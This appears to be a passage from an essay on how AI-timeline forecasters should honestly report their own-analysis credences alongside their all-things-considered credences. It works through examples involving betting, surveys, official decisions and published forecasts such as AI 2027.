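| "My analysis gives 15%." | Her analysis gives 15%, and she believes it. | Only the first part |
| "It won't arrive before 2029." | She is confident of this, unless they know she is acting as an advocate. | Depends on the reader |
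| "Here is the case for a long timeline." | She has an argument to offer. | Yes |

The third wording can mislead readers even though it is literally true. Most people believe their own analyses, so readers will assume that she does too unless she tells them otherwise.

Suppose she sells a friend the ticket that pays $100 if no such AI arrives before 2029. He has read "I give it 15%" and trusts her, so he offers $70. By her own credence the ticket is worth $49, so she expects to make $21 because he believed her. If he had read only "here is the case for a long timeline", he might still overpay, but because he found the argument convincing.

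Reporting only the 51% can mislead people as well. Suppose someone surveys the five forecasters and averages their answers, assuming that each has worked independently. With the dissenter's own impression of 15%, the average is 51%. If she answers 51%, it comes to

(0.51 + 4 × 0.60) / 5 = 2.91 / 5 ≈ 0.58

because the survey now counts her colleagues' opinions twice, once directly and once through her. So the figure that is right for a friend with $70 is wrong for the survey.

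### Reporting two figures

Gregory Lewis, who defended strong modesty, noticed the same difficulty. In his oak tree example, suppose Adam stays at 80% while Beatrice moves from 40% to 60%. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, then averages everyone's opinions. If he uses Beatrice's new figure, he gets 60%, which gives Adam's opinion one and a half times its proper weight. The three original opinions average only 53%.

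Lewis recommends separating the two numbers, by saying for example that one's credence is 80% by one's own lights but 60% once one has counted one's peers. He thinks the first is usually the more helpful one to publish, since other people can then do their own averaging, and that the second is mostly for private use. That is good advice for a group whose members will actually do the averaging. A reader who wants a single number to act on needs the second one, and it takes only another sentence to supply it. The dissenter might write:

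> My own analysis gives a 15% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive before 2029. Four colleagues whom I consider just as reliable each say 60%. Taking their forecasts into account, I put the chance at about 51%, and I would bet using that figure.

Her essay also rests on the claim about computing power, so she could add:

> From here on I assume that AI research is badly short of computing power for experiments. I think this is about 40% likely. I'm defending it because few other people are working on it.

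She should date both statements, because a forecast can go out of date almost at once. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's spring forecasts, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter compared his medians with those of two of the group's forecasters. After checking his numbers more closely, he wrote that the comparison wasn't accurate. He had moved towards slightly longer timelines while thinking about what his views should be, and he remarked that they weren't very stable.

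It can also be hard to identify one's own impression. Someone who hears that AGI is ten years away for certain technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded her, when she has only adopted the speaker's date. The two figures can also become hard to tell apart over time. The dissenter wrote down her 15% before she saw any other forecasts, so it is unusually free of their influence. If a colleague later shows her a mistake in it, she should change both figures.

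### Who pays for a misunderstanding

Fellow forecasters are the readers most likely to recognise advocacy, and they can check her spreadsheet. They can still be misled if they take 15% for her all-things-considered credence. They would think she had heard four forecasts of 60% and not moved at all, which would suggest that she knows something they don't, so they may move further towards her than her analysis justifies. They may also waste time trying to talk her out of a view she doesn't hold. But they can ask her what she means, and she will probably learn of the misunderstanding quickly.

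Officials usually ask for a forecast because they have to make a decision. If the dissenter answers 15% to the agency that is deciding whether to prepare for such an AI, the agency will reasonably wait. But with the figures used earlier, her own credence implies that the expected loss from waiting is 15.5 units higher than from preparing. That loss would fall on the agency and the people it is supposed to protect, while she would be unaffected unless somebody later asked how she reached her figure.

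She could still argue one side at a hearing if another witness argues the other and the officials know about the arrangement, as a jury does at a trial. If an official asks what she herself expects, her honest answer is 51%.

She can also advise officials to plan for an outcome without exaggerating its probability, as Mowshowitz did for short timelines in November 2026. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline rather than a possibility. But he also wrote that a plan must not depend on humanity having more time than that, and must still work if things take longer.

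The public has the least chance to ask questions. Most people will see one line of the essay, perhaps in someone else's article, and they will take "expert gives 15%" to mean that an expert believes 15%. Plakias restricts her defence to philosophical publishing, and her point that readers can assess the argument for themselves hardly applies to a headline. A misunderstanding then harms individuals, such as a student who chooses a degree because of it. An advocate of short timelines can do the same kind of harm. Her own analysis might give 60%, while she believes 24% after taking her peers' views into account. If she tells the public 60%, someone may abandon a three-year qualification that she would privately advise him to finish.

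So the order of the figures should depend on the reader. Forecasters may want the 15% first, while officials and the public need the 51% first. Putting both in one sentence also helps, since people who quote her will often quote only one sentence.

### Saying where a forecast came from

Sam Clarke, who ran the survey on deference, suspected in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022) that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when nearly everything they knew came from perhaps ten people. This could make the whole community overconfident. Clarke advised people to explain whose judgement their figure rests on, instead of just saying "median 2040", and to ask others to do the same.

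In one of Clarke's sample answers, the speaker spent 30 minutes putting his own numbers into a well-known forecasting framework and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether he accepts all of the framework's assumptions. In another, the speaker just defers to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. The first answer is close to what the dissenter needs, because it reports a model's result without committing the speaker to the model.

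In a footnote, Clarke added that it may not be bad for groups to settle on different timelines, since some people should be doing serious work from each of several assumptions. This doesn't require anyone to believe the assumption they work from. Together with the main advice, it suggests that a group can build its research on long timelines as long as its members don't present that assumption as an independent forecast.

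Events in 2026 showed why it helps to name a source. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40. The best model then managed about five. By 5 March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Someone who had said "I defer to Cotra", rather than only repeating her numbers, would have known to look again.

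### A scenario with a date in its title

*AI 2027* is a harder case. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, they called it their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. They wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, that the scenario was one of many possible futures, and that it wasn't a recommendation. They also invited people to argue against it and planned prizes for the best alternatives.

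On this evidence, they were offering the scenario as a forecast, not as an assumption for the sake of discussion. But a best guess at a whole sequence of events can still be improbable. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The authors' medians were also later than the year in their title. They had to add a note about this, which suggests that readers had been treating the title much as they would treat "I give it 15%". Both the scenario and the medians were sincere, even though they didn't match. A line directly under the title giving each author's median would have made this clear.

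Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and expected its effects to spread through the economy over decades. They explained that calling AI a normal technology was a description of AI at the time, a prediction about its future and a recommendation about how to treat it. This unusually clear explanation lets readers agree with part of the view. An official might doubt the prediction and still think the recommendation sensible. But nobody can work out from the phrase "normal technology" how likely either author thinks AGI is to arrive before 2029, and it would be a mistake to attribute a number to them.

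In November 2026 the AI Futures Project separated its figures more clearly. Lifland and colleagues reported the results of several simple extrapolations and of their main model, and gave their all-things-considered forecasts in a separate section. They also wrote that if automated researchers were coming in 2027, it was urgent to pause or slow AI development. That recommendation bears on the forecast, which assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives automated researchers a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Her overall credence is then 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%. If she reports the 60%, she has to state the condition, even if people often drop it when they repeat the number.

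### Changing one's mind in public

Daniel Kokotajlo changed his published forecasts more than once in 2026. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for the Automated Coder, the group's earliest milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's timelines shortened only slightly in August. The much larger change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic.

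Kokotajlo dissented from expert opinion at large throughout, but it is hard to say when he was wrong. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened in its first nine months. On quantitative measures, progress had been only about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%, so the scenario looked too aggressive. But by November, the group calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. By that measure, both the scenario and the group's later, supposedly better-informed model had been too cautious.

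The scenario was useful whichever verdict turns out to be right. Because it gave dates and quantities, its authors could measure how far the world was running behind it, and they used the result as another way to forecast. They could then see from METR's estimate how badly their newer model had done, because that model also gave definite probabilities. A vaguer dissenter would have been much harder to refute and would have taught the group much less. The authors' medians were later than the scenario's dates, but this seems not to have mattered, since progress can be measured against a scenario just as well when its authors expect the world to fall behind it.

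This is some evidence that dissent can help a group even when it is mistaken, but people can make almost any error look useful in retrospect. The evidence would be more convincing if the group had learned something from the dissenter that it wouldn't have learned at about the same time anyway. Mowshowitz complained that many people who changed their timelines in November should have done so months earlier, based on what AI companies were already reporting. If he is right, a group can have an active dissenter arguing for shorter timelines and still take in the evidence late.

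Forecasters in the minority could also make the majority's mistake. In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of falling for company hype. When he revisited the article in October 2026, he found that the capabilities he had projected for the end of the year were too modest. His critics had pushed him in the wrong direction, but his article gave enough figures for anyone to see how far off he was.

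The dissenter may have to do the same. Suppose a leading company replaces its human researchers with AI in the spring of 2028. That would count heavily against the analysis behind her 15%, though it wouldn't prove the figure unreasonable, since things with a 15% chance do happen. Her work could still have helped if, for example, it had led her colleagues to notice that they were treating the effect of extra computing power as an effect of AI. But that wouldn't help an agency that put off its preparations because it thought she believed 15%, when her essay had left out her 51%.
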